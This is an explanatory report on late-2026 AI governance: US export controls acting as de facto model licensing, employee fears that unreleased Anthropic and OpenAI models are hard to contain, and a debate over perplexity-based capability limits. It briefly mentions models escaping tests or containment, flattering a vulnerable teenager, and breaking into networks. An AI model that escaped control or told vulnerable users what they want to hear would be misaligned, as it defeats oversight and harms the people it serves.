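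The administration described its actions in terms of national security and cooperation. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports one analysis that calls this a licensing system in practice.

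Executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation told Politico that the improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). With a published rule, companies at least know what they have to do, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

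An official who avoids the word "safety" can therefore still restrict a model before it has hurt anyone. The choice of words, however, affects which dangers officials take into account. Export controls suit a model that a foreign army might steal or misuse, but they work poorly against a model that tells a depressed teenager what he wants to hear or one that breaks out of a test inside the United States.

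International bodies continued to use the older language. Andersen reported in *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (2026) that while Vance rejected global governance, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for common standards and for ways to catch risks before they become hard to handle. Andy Burnham took a middle position at Prime Minister's Questions in London, describing AI as posing "risks to national security".

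### Models that already exist but nobody outside can use

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

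These models don't fit either framing well. They already exist, so the worry about them is not hypothetical. But the public can't use them, so they don't do the damage that ordinary products do. Outsiders also can't check the employees' fears, which makes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators more important than it looked in September. Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He may be right about forecasts for the next decade, but here the employees had tested the systems they were describing, and their critics had not.

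Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that never releases a model can still use it to write code and run experiments, so the model could still escape or help build a more dangerous successor. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Six days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Brockman had declared in September that the age of AGI had begun. For him, when to be careful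 no longer depends on whether AGI has arrived.

The limits need a measure, and OpenAI suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had chosen at random among four words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so an agreement could forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

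On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A model can learn by trial and error to break into a network or finish a week's programming without getting better at predicting the next word, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep making its models more powerful this way.
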